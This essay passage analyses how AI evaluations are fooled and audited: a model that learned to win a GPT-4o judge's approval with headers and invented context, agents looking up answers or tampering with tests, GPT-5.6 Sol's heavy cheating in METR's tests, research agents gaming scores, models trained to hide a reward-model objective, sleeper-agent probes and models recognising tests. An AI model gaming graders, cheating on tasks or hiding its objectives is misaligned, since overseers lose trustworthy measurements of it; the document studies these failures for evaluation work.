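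Providers can also train on data they get from the Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 test prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little, which suggests the model had mostly adapted to Arena-style prompts. The Arena objects that an LLM judge grades ArenaHard, so the result does not show how human voters would have responded. ArenaHard's ranking of models had correlated closely with the Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained to do well on Arena prompts.

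### The rules now in force

In its first public response to the study, which Willison quotes, the Arena said that it publishes a score only for the model a provider releases. Willison objected that this did not address the selection problem, since the provider chooses which model to release after seeing the scores. The Arena has since changed its rules.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows any provider to test several unreleased variants. Each needs at least 1,000 votes before the Arena privately shares its results, unless the provider withdraws it first. If the provider then releases a tested model, its score is marked as preliminary until the released version has enough votes. The final score is completely free of luck from the earlier votes only if it excludes them. In the example with ten variants, the score would still be about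 6 points too high after adding 2,000 fresh votes to the original 1,200.

The rules also address the problem with Llama 4. A provider that previews a model publicly on the Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the previewed one. If they differ, the Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the released version.

Singh and colleagues had also asked for a fixed limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and for publication of every variant's score. The rules include neither change. Unless every score is published, someone reading the leaderboard can't tell whether a top model was its developer's only attempt or the best of 27.

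## Accidents reported from automatic grading

Collecting human votes is slow, so developers often use an LLM judge instead, both to reward a model during training and to test it afterwards. Jinyan Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a training run in which a model learned to exploit such a judge. Su's team found this by accident. It was trying to train models to decline unanswerable questions without getting worse at mathematics or factual questions, and one run produced a result that looked too good.

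### One run out of 16

The team trained four language models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on four mixes of tasks, for a total of 16 runs. One mix was all mathematics, one was all factual questions from the public dataset HotpotQA, and two combined these with unanswerable questions. On the factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each response with a reference answer and marked it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct response earned 1 point and anything else earned 0. GPT-4o followed long grading instructions that OpenAI had written for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

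The team also tested the models on SimpleQA, with GPT-4o as the judge, but never trained them on its questions. When trained only on HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, scored about 5% on SimpleQA for about 400 training steps. Over the next few hundred steps, its SimpleQA score rose to about 95%, and its HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to about 95%.

Su first compared this run with the other 15, and none of them had a similar jump. If GPT-4o had become more lenient, the other runs' scores should have risen too. The comparison doesn't show why only this run was affected. The team reports one run for each combination of model and tasks, so the cause could have been that combination or chance.

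Su was suspicious partly because the rise was so sudden. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. A rare trick can spread quickly under this method. If a style of answer starts at one in a million and its odds grow by 5% with each step, it takes more than 200 steps to reach 5% of answers, but only about 120 more to reach 95%. A real skill could spread in the same way, so the sudden rise was a reason to investigate but didn't show that the model had found a trick.

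### Searching for the reference answer

Su then checked whether the responses contained the reference answer, or at least its significant words. This check and the later ones used responses from the end of training to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of these responses correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer.

The 95% comes from a different snapshot, the curve recorded during training. Su calls the fixed sample cleaner but doesn't explain why its score is so much lower. The gap is too large to be chance, because the standard error with 150 questions is about 4 points. The checks therefore show what produced the 31.3%, and probably but not certainly what produced the 95%.

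Su's summary also words the 6.7% differently from the table. It describes 6.7% as the share of "correct" responses that contained the reference answer, whereas in the table it is the share of all responses. Converting the table's percentages to counts makes the difference clear:

| Out of 150 responses | Before training | After training on HotpotQA only |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correct by GPT-4o | 8 | 47 |
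| Marked correct and containing the reference answer | 7 | 7 |
| Marked correct without containing it | 1 | 40 |
| Containing the reference answer, whatever the mark | 12 | 10 |

GPT-4o marked 47 responses correct, and seven of them (15%) contained the reference answer. Training added 39 approvals, all of them false by this measure. If the search for the reference answer is treated as a gold label, GPT-4o's false positive rate rose from 1 in 138 wrong responses (0.7%) to 40 in 140 (29%).

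Searching for the reference answer's words can miss a correct answer that is worded differently, and it can accept a wrong answer that happens to mention the right name. But before training, only one of the eight approved responses lacked the reference answer, so unusual wording was rarely a problem. Longer responses have more chances to include the right words by accident, yet the number of matches fell slightly after training, even though the trained model wrote much longer responses.

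GPT-4o had the reference answer every time, but its comparison of that answer with the response was the weak point. A gold label therefore does not protect a measurement by itself, because the grader can still compare it with the response incorrectly.

### Repeating the grading

The judge's settings allowed some randomness, so Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five more times. Scores on SimpleQA ranged from 32% to 34%, and 95% to 97% of responses got the same grade in all five runs. On HotpotQA, where GPT-4o had originally marked 50.7% correct, scores ranged from 48.7% to 51.3%.

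This ruled out an unlucky grading run as the explanation. It did not test whether the grades were right, because each run used the same judge, instructions and responses. Averaging the runs removes random errors but not an error that recurs in every run, just as averaging ratings does not remove a mistake that all the raters share. One would also expect high agreement between runs after successful reward hacking, since training reinforces a trick more strongly when it reliably raises the judge's grades.

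The spread of the five scores also understates the uncertainty about the model. Their standard deviation was about 1 point, but a new sample of 150 questions would typically change the score by about 4 points by chance alone.

### The same answers in a new format

To find out what had changed in the responses, if not the quality of the answers, Su read a number of them and counted formatting features. On HotpotQA, 59% of the trained model's responses contained headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained a section labelled "Key context" with invented content, compared with at most 13% elsewhere. The responses also used more bold text and bullet points.

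These counts show what changed, but not whether the changes influenced the judge. To test that, Su had GPT-4o rewrite several models' responses with headers, bullets and more structure, without changing the answers. GPT-4o then graded the new versions. Su repeated the test with a second rewriting model, labelled "GPT-5 (o3)", although GPT-5 and o3 are separate OpenAI models.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Test | Original score | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by the second model |
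|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics only | SimpleQA | 3.3% | 14.7% | Not reported |
| Mixed tasks | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| None | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Mixed tasks | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

The strength of this design is that it doesn't need gold labels. If rewriting leaves every answer unchanged, the share of correct answers $c$ is the same before and after, and any change in the approval rate must come from the judge's sensitivity $s$ or false positive rate $f$:

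$$a' - a = c\,(s' - s) + (1-c)(f' - f)$$

For the untrained model, GPT-4o approved 26 of the 150 rewritten SimpleQA responses, but a search for the reference answers found them in only 12 of the originals. If the rewriting preserved the answers, at least 14 of the approvals were therefore false, compared with one before the rewriting. The judge was therefore already biased towards structured responses before training, and training could exploit that bias, much as length and formatting won votes on the public leaderboards.

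The main doubt about the test is whether the rewriting preserved the answers. GPT-4o can recall many more facts than a model with 4 billion parameters, and it may have corrected some mistakes as it tidied the text. The second rewriting model produced larger gains for the models that had not learned the trick, perhaps because it formatted the answers better or corrected more of them. Su could separate these explanations by searching the rewritten responses for the reference answers, or by adding headers and bullets with a simple program that has no knowledge of the subject.

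Su argues that the HotpotQA-only model's scores barely changed because it had already found the style that the judge scored highest. The results only partly support this. With GPT-4o as the rewriter, the model's SimpleQA score rose by 10 points, nearly as much as the other models' scores. In the other three comparisons, its score fell by 1.3 to 5.3 points, or two to eight responses, which could be due to chance.

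Formatting also seems to explain only part of the exploit. Rewriting raised the untrained model's SimpleQA score by 12 to 15 points, while training raised it by 26. The rest may have come from the invented context or from details of style that the rewriters did not reproduce. A more direct test would be to remove the headers, bullets and context sections from the trained model's responses, one feature at a time, and regrade the responses.

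### Why a new test set did not help

Developers keep test questions out of training so that a model can't score well by memorising the answers. The model had never trained on SimpleQA's questions, but GPT-4o graded its responses in both training and testing. The model had learned how to get a response past GPT-4o, and that worked on any question GPT-4o graded. The rise in its SimpleQA score was therefore evidence only that the trick worked on new questions, although a rise on an unfamiliar test would normally be good evidence of real learning.

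A different grader without the same bias would have helped more than different questions. Correcting the judge's score with error rates measured on the untrained model would have failed, because the false positive rate had since risen about 40-fold.

The team replaced the judge with one that followed five lines of instructions and could reply only "correct" or "incorrect", and removed the randomness from the judge's settings. Su says that many later runs, with different models, data and instructions, have had no reward hacking. This is encouraging, but 15 of the 16 original runs had looked normal too. If the new judge still led to an obvious exploit in one run out of 16, the probability of seeing none would fall below 5% only after about 47 runs.

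The team also uses the new judge for both training and testing, so a subtler exploit could again raise both scores. As an easy first check, the team could have the new judge grade the 40 falsely approved responses. If the judge rejected them, the team would know that this fault was fixed, but the judge could still have others.

### Agents that get around the task

Models can exploit other automatic graders besides judges. Software often grades tests of AI agents, which can run programs or search the web. In late 2025, NIST, the US government's standards institute, reported that evaluators had caught agents cheating on such tests. The agents had interfered with the tests that graded them, looked up answers online, and, when asked to fix a bug, found information about how programmers had later fixed it.

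NIST defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, so a model can cheat without breaking a written rule or understanding that the evaluator would object. This definition is sensible when the aim is to interpret a score. If an agent found the answer to a coding problem on a website, its score is weak evidence of its coding ability, whatever led it to look there. NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions scores lower than one that exploits them.

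The account gives two ways to estimate how much cheating affects scores. In one, Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many test datasets, and models' performance fell by about 15%. Some of that drop could come from losing legitimate material on the same site, so it is not a clean measure of cheating.

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic took a different approach by making versions of common tests that no model could pass honestly. When no correct solution exists, the share of correct answers is zero, and the formula for approval reduces to

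$$a = f$$

Because the tasks are impossible, every pass is a false positive, and the experimenters don't have to inspect the work to know it. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. The design clearly measures cheating on impossible tasks, but models may cheat less when they can find an honest solution.

### Three time horizons for one model

Even after evaluators detect cheating, they must decide how to count it. METR (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, faced this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

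METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
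| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer, the lowest figure is about the same as that for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

All three treatments are guesses about what would have happened if the model had not cheated. Suppose it honestly completes a share $h$ of the tasks of some length and cheats on a share $k$. Let $w$ be the unknown share of the cheated tasks that it could have completed honestly. Its true success rate is then

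$$h + k\,w$$

Counting cheating as failure assumes that $w$ is 0, and counting it as success assumes that $w$ is 1. Discarding the cheated attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. For example, if a model honestly completes three of ten long tasks, fails three and cheats on four, its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the cheated attempts are discarded.

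A change of this size in the success rate on the longest tasks has a large effect on the time horizon. The estimate falls within the range that METR tested if that rate is below half, but METR has to extrapolate to tasks much longer than any in the test if it is well above half. Discarding the attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for the middle estimate is so wide.

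Even the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, could be too high, because any cheating METR missed counts as success in every row. If METR caught all the cheating, 11.3 hours is a cautious estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of others on software and research tasks.

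METR also discloses that OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. It says this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk based on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### A bug that left the curves looking normal

A measurement can also look misleadingly healthy when no model has exploited anything. An example is the one-line bug in the TRL training library, which Bajaj identifies as the subject of pull request 6594 (a proposed change to the code). Bajaj's account is unverified, and some of its details are doubtful.

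The bug affected GRPO's KL penalty on distance from a reference model. Each token in an answer has its own penalty $k_t$, which the software should multiply by a correction $r_t$ for that token. With one setting, the software multiplied every penalty by the average correction $\bar r$ instead. For an answer with $T$ tokens, the resulting error is

$$\sum_t r_t k_t - \bar r \sum_t k_t = T \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(r, k)$$

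The covariance measures whether tokens with large corrections also tend to have large penalties. If two tokens have corrections of 0.5 and 1.5 and penalties of 0.1 and 0.3, multiplying each penalty by its own correction gives the right total, 0.50, but using the average correction for both gives 0.40. Both totals look ordinary, and a curve that adds up thousands of them would not show which calculation was used.

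Bajaj's case study doesn't compare runs with and without the bug, so it can't show how much the bug harmed the resulting models. Bajaj also describes the average as an ordinary average of ratios to the reference model, while Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, part of the library's documentation, describes a geometric mean of ratios to an earlier version of the policy.

The bug could only have harmed runs that used whole-answer ratios and kept a KL penalty, and the number of affected runs is unknown. Bajaj says that any GRPO run with whole-answer ratios would have had the fault, which is too broad. Hugging Face's recommended settings for the main method that uses these ratios include a KL coefficient of zero, which multiplies the penalty by zero, so an error inside it has no effect.

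### Why accident reports do not give a rate

These reports show that such failures happen and how a team can diagnose them, but not how common the failures are, because any that nobody noticed or published are missing. Five reports could come from ten failures, half of which became public, or from 500 failures, 1% of which became public.

Large and sudden failures are also more likely to be noticed. Su investigated because a small model's score had jumped to 95%. If the score had risen gradually from 5% to 12%, the team might have mistaken the rise for ordinary progress and not searched for the reference answers. Published cases therefore probably make judge exploits look more dramatic than they usually are.

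Su's one run out of 16 does not give a usable rate either. The runs are not a random sample of similar training runs, because Su wrote the post after something had gone wrong, and teams whose runs all look normal rarely publish anything about them. Even in a random sample, one run out of 16 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 30%.

Bajaj classified 10% of 50 incidents as failures of evaluation. Bajaj says these are the most likely to be underreported, because no alarm goes off and users can't easily trace a problem back to a faulty test. Fourteen of the 50 were composites Bajaj built from anonymised business cases, so the 10% is not a rate among real incidents, even apart from underreporting.

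To estimate how often these accidents happen, researchers would have to choose a set of training runs in advance and apply the same checks to all of them, including runs with unremarkable scores. They would still count only the accidents that the checks can detect. METR makes a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to hide them.

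## Tests of methods for detecting exploited ratings

Su's team found its exploited judge by accident, so the discovery doesn't measure how many similar faults the same checks would have missed. To measure that, researchers can plant a fault in a model, hide it from the investigators, and count how often they find it. Because the researchers know the fault is there, it is a gold label for testing the detection method.

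Software testers call this error seeding and use it to estimate how many ordinary bugs a program contains. If they assume that a search finds the same share of ordinary bugs as of planted ones, then

$$\text{ordinary bugs} \approx \text{ordinary bugs found} \times \frac{\text{planted bugs}}{\text{planted bugs found}}$$

Suppose a search finds 15 of 20 planted bugs and six ordinary ones. If ordinary bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, there are an estimated eight ordinary bugs in total, so two are still hidden. But if ordinary bugs are only half as easy to find, there are 16 of them and ten are still hidden. Tests on language models also assume that planted and ordinary flaws are equally easy to find, and there is less reason to trust that assumption for language models.

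### A game with a planted fault

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a game of this kind. One group of researchers made up 52 reward-model biases, such as scoring any recipe higher if it contains chocolate, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents that described them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases. The model also exploited the other five, though all these behaviours were connected only by the documents' claim that reward models score them highly. At first its responses readily revealed what it was doing, so the researchers also trained it to conceal the reason.

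Four other teams investigated the model without knowing how their colleagues had trained it. After letting them investigate freely, Anthropic told them about one of the odd behaviours and asked what caused it and what other behaviours had the same cause. Three teams correctly attributed it to biases in the reward model and identified all 52 biases.

The team that failed was not allowed to see the training data. The successful teams all found the few documents about reward-model biases in their sample of the data, and could then read the list or prompt the model for full details on the subject.

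On the best-performing team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features people can try to interpret. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features that became active. One feature responded most strongly to training documents about reward-model biases.

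The teams also tried simpler methods. They catalogued strange replies and asked the model to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening of its answer as a hidden scratchpad, and the model sometimes continued by revealing that it was taking care not to mention reward models.

With only four teams, the number of successes is weak evidence. Three teams succeeded, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. If data access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the data. The better evidence that access mattered is that all three successful teams got their answer from the data.

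Anthropic later found that the 90-minute success did not require a sparse autoencoder. An ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, found the documents equally well when given the same sentence. The autoencoder did better when the researchers started from an omelette recipe containing chocolate. Semantic search returned only more recipes, but some of the autoencoder features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model biases. The researchers switched those features on and off and confirmed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate.

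Real training data may contain no documents that explain a model's fault. A reader on LessWrong suggested that much of the method might fail if a model learned its hidden behaviour through reinforcement learning rather than from such documents. One of the researchers agreed that the explicit documents were probably important to all the techniques. The sycophantic ChatGPT update was probably closer to the reader's case, since users' ratings could have reinforced flattery without any document describing it.

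The game also included no ordinary model, and the teams knew that something was wrong with the one they had. It therefore measured the sensitivity of an audit but not its false positive rate. Giving some teams an ordinary model, without telling any team which kind it had, would measure both.

### Rebuilding the model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B and released it so that others could test auditing methods on it. They used the same invented documents and a simpler training method based on pairs of answers. In a final stage, Claude wrote questions meant to draw out a confession, and the team trained the model to prefer the answers that hid the objective.

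Before that stage, automated questioning often got the model to reveal its objective. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the questioner had been given that objective. This drop is less surprising because the questions came from the same system that had produced the training questions.

Two techniques from the original study gave a fairer test, because the final stage had not trained the model against them. One makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to keep secrets may not apply. The other has it complete a description of an assistant that behaves strangely. In the original study, the first revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. In the replication, both rates were close to zero.

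Sheshadri and colleagues ran each technique 100 times. At its original rate, the second technique would have worked about 11 times, so its failure reflects a real difference between the two models. Even at its original rate of 1.2%, the first would have produced no confessions about 30% of the time, so its failure is very weak evidence of a difference.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder that another group had trained on ordinary conversations with the original Llama. Among the 20 most active features, they found one that responded when the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text. The researchers did not run an auditing game. They also knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a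 team that didn't.

### A probe that failed on a different model

Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe that detects a planted fault also detects the misleading outputs of a model trained with RLHF. A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's internal activations. To build the original probe, researchers recorded the activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and subtracted one set from the other. They then scored each new output by how far its activations pointed in the resulting direction.

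Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had tried this on a sleeper agent, a model that several of them had earlier helped train to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in its input. The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad output higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 50%.

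Wen and colleagues replaced the simple direction with a small neural network, tried many settings, and reported the best result for each model. This probe still worked well on the sleeper agent, but on their own model it was little better than guessing. Picking the best of many settings usually makes a detector look better than it is, so a poor choice of settings probably doesn't explain the failure.

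They conclude that deliberately planted deception may differ in kind from deception that emerges in training. One plausible reason is that a sleeper agent has two behaviors and a trigger that switches between them, so a probe may detect the switch without any information about whether the program works. A model that writes a wrong program after RLHF may simply have made a mistake, with nothing in its activations to mark the program as wrong. In that case, no probe could find the error, but running more tests on the program could.

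However, the two models differed in other ways besides how their faults arose. To isolate the effect of RLHF, the researchers could run the same probe on their model as it was before that training. If the probe also failed there, it would be a poor detector of ordinary mistakes, and RLHF would not be the reason for its failure.

The truncated training inputs that Chandna and colleagues found are another reason for doubt, because a model that learned to answer without the necessary text may make different mistakes from one that had it. The result is still good evidence that detecting one planted fault doesn't guarantee detecting a different fault, but weaker evidence that naturally occurring faults are harder to detect in general.

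### Research agents working towards a score

Alignment research can itself produce apparent improvements when AI agents do it and work towards a score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model supplies the labels for training a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

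$$\frac{\text{trained model} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

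The 97% is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the experiment, that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. Some of the winning score may therefore be luck, as with the best of many variants on a leaderboard.

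Results on other tasks better show how useful the methods were. The best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The other method the researchers tried recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account, it used one that had recovered 78% of the gap, so the trial does not show how the method that recovered 97% would have done.

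The agents also found several ways to game the score:

| What the agents did | Why it raised the score |
|---|---|
| Chose the most common answer to each maths problem | That answer was often correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher |
| Grouped programs by the model that had written them | Some groups contained more correct programs than others |
| Trained with many random seeds and kept the best result | The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high |
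| Changed one test answer at a time and resubmitted | The score rose when the new answer was right |
| Ran the programs they were supposed to assess | The results showed which programs worked |

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, although they had worked to make the tasks resistant to cheating. They disqualified the entries they caught. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when agents were allowed around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. With higher limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

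Testing on different data did not expose all the tricks either. The researchers had set aside harder maths and coding problems, but methods that relied on patterns in the data scored well on those too. The harder problems presumably had the same patterns, just as Su's new questions had the same judge.

### Stronger checks on the agents' results

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported a larger study with several independent checks. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would correct ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each fault, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score was the geometric mean of the share of possible improvement achieved on each benchmark, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored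 zero. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

| Check | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark that the agents never saw | The top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults | Some of these tests came from the same source as a benchmark the agents had used |
| Petri, an automated audit with conversations of one, three or five turns | The chosen method did better for almost every fault and length | Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the conversations and judged them |
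| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The gains remained | Whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks |

For the second and third checks, the researchers chose the leading method that scored best on the unseen benchmark. Because they used that benchmark to choose the method but didn't use Petri, the Petri results are more reliable evidence. The main weakness of the Petri results is that Claude models also did the research, so the judge may share some of those models' blind spots.

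The researchers also checked whether training had damaged the models' other abilities. They rejected a method only if its confidence interval on one of three capability tests fell entirely below the original model's. With tests of this size, a method could lose about 11 points and still pass. All ten winning methods scored lower on the instruction-following test, and five lost between 9.5 and 12 points.

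None of these losses was large enough to fail the check. But if training had not affected this ability and the comparisons were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only once in 1,024 times. The comparisons were not fully independent, because the ten faults involved only five starting models, and an unusually high first score for one model would affect every comparison with it. Even so, the pattern suggests a real loss that the separate checks missed.

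Chen and colleagues also used a language model to look for cheating in the records of the agents' work, and confirmed it for 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agents retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, they copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 methods was among the winners that the researchers reported.

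The 2.4% includes only the cheating that Chen and colleagues caught. If they caught half of it, the true figure would be nearly 5%. To estimate how much the monitor misses, researchers could use error seeding, adding records with known cheating and counting how many it flags. But the planted cheating would have to be as well hidden as the agents' own, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

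The agents' best methods also beat the proposals of 28 human researchers on all seven faults for which people had submitted any. The researchers who ran the study don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their proposals after seeing results, while each of the agents' scores was the best of roughly 150. Another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has a more modest title and describes the human methods as "one-shot".

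In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its Petri alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The experiment lacked an independent check because the agents had worked towards the same Petri score that was used to measure their success.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even if no agent cheats, automated research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers falsely confident that a model is safe. Chen and colleagues reply that their task is comparatively safe to automate because they use an objective benchmark to judge whether a fix works. Their reply holds only if each benchmark measures the fault it is meant to measure.

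### A detector that exposed faulty labels

In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that several of those benchmarks don't. They were testing Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities, as a detector of the same ten faults. They ran small models on 44 benchmarks, mostly from the August study, and compared Jev's answers with the labels from each benchmark's own scoring method.

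In one of the sycophancy benchmarks, a user suggests an answer to a factual question, and the benchmark labels the model's reply sycophantic if it is wrong. But the tested model got 44 of 50 questions wrong even when the user suggested nothing, so most of its wrong answers were probably not due to flattery.

The researchers then relabelled the replies according to whether the model had moved towards the user's suggestion. Giving Jev the true answers raised its AUROC on the original labels from 0.540 to 0.941, but lowered it on the new labels from 0.712 to 0.288. Jev apparently used the answers to grade correctness, which scored well on the original labels.

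The agents in the August study had used this benchmark as one of their targets for sycophancy, so part of their gain on it could have come from better factual answers rather than less deference to users. The results on the unseen benchmark and the Petri audits make it unlikely that this explains the whole improvement, but the target benchmark was less objective than it seemed. Guo and colleagues also found that a prompt-injection benchmark meant to test whether a model obeys instructions hidden in its input instead measures how accurately the model carries them out, so a model that obeyed but did the task badly could count as safe.

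Jev was a fairly good detector overall. With one general question per benchmark, its median AUROC was 0.886 across the 31 benchmarks where the researchers could ask one. It agreed with human labels on harmful replies about as well as the benchmark's usual LLM judge did. Jev cost $0.30 for 19 benchmarks, compared with $18.96 for their judges.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.886 can still raise many false alarms. If scores for good and bad replies are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that catches 80% of bad replies also flags about 20% of good ones. When 2% of replies are bad, only about 8% of the flagged replies are actually bad. Jev's probabilities also do not show how common failures are. On a typical benchmark, their average differed from the true failure rate by 12.5 percentage points.

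The median AUROC was higher on benchmarks with unvalidated labels (0.949) than on those with validated labels (0.872). The unvalidated benchmarks may have been easier, but most of their labels came from LLM judges, so Jev may also make some of the same mistakes as the judges.

The error analysis can't rule this out. After setting aside the faulty benchmarks, the researchers classified the remaining disagreements between Jev and the labels, and attributed 25% of them to errors by Jev. A single reader did the classifying. The 25% isn't Jev's error rate, because the analysis covered only disagreements. If Jev and a judge both approve the same bad reply, the analysis misses it.

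The models in these tests had also not been trained against Jev. Jev's false positive rate might rise if they were, as GPT-4o's did in Su's experiment.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Psychologists face a similar problem with demand characteristics, which are clues that let people guess an experiment's purpose and act as they think the experimenter expects. Language models have trained on a lot of text about reward models and safety tests, so they have the information to make such guesses. Reinforcement learning can strengthen this guessing when a correct guess about the grader earns a higher score.

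Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI found signs of this in *Stress-Testing Deliberative Alignment* (2025). An experimental model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated in 2.0% of its runs early in its reinforcement learning and in 20.6% later in the same training, which was meant only to improve its abilities. The model speculated about what the scoring might reward and sometimes searched for the grading program.

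Such a change could make a model look safer in tests without improving its behaviour in ordinary use. Suppose the model misbehaves in 10% of the runs where it does not recognise a test and never in the others. If it recognised the test in 2.0% of runs, a developer would measure a failure rate of 9.8%. If it did so in 20.6% of runs, the measured rate would be 7.9%.

The real effect could be larger or smaller than in this example, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, or mention a test without changing what it does. It is also unclear why the experimental model reasoned this way. It might have been scheming, meaning that it hid aims of its own, or it might only have learned that thinking about the grader leads to more reward. Researchers could help tell these apart by removing the clues that suggest a test. A habit triggered by those clues should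 then fade, but a model with aims of its own would still have a reason to pursue them.

The auditing-game models allow a more controlled test of whether information about a grader changes behaviour. Researchers showed the models a news article about a newly invented preference, such as one for bullet points, and attributed the preference either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. Sheshadri and colleagues report that training increased the original model's tendency to favour reward models' preferences over others' by 11 percentage points. In their own version of the model, the increase was small and could have been due to chance. The original result shows that a model can learn to respond to who is grading it, but the researchers had trained it to do so.

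In the August study's experiments on larger models and on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made the models more aware of being evaluated. This precaution is sensible, but it misses any awareness that their measure doesn't detect. Developers can avoid many of the clues that reveal an evaluation by grading samples of real conversations, as OpenAI did when it measured sycophancy in GPT-5. But real conversations have no planted faults, so developers would again need gold labels to count the failures their grader missed.
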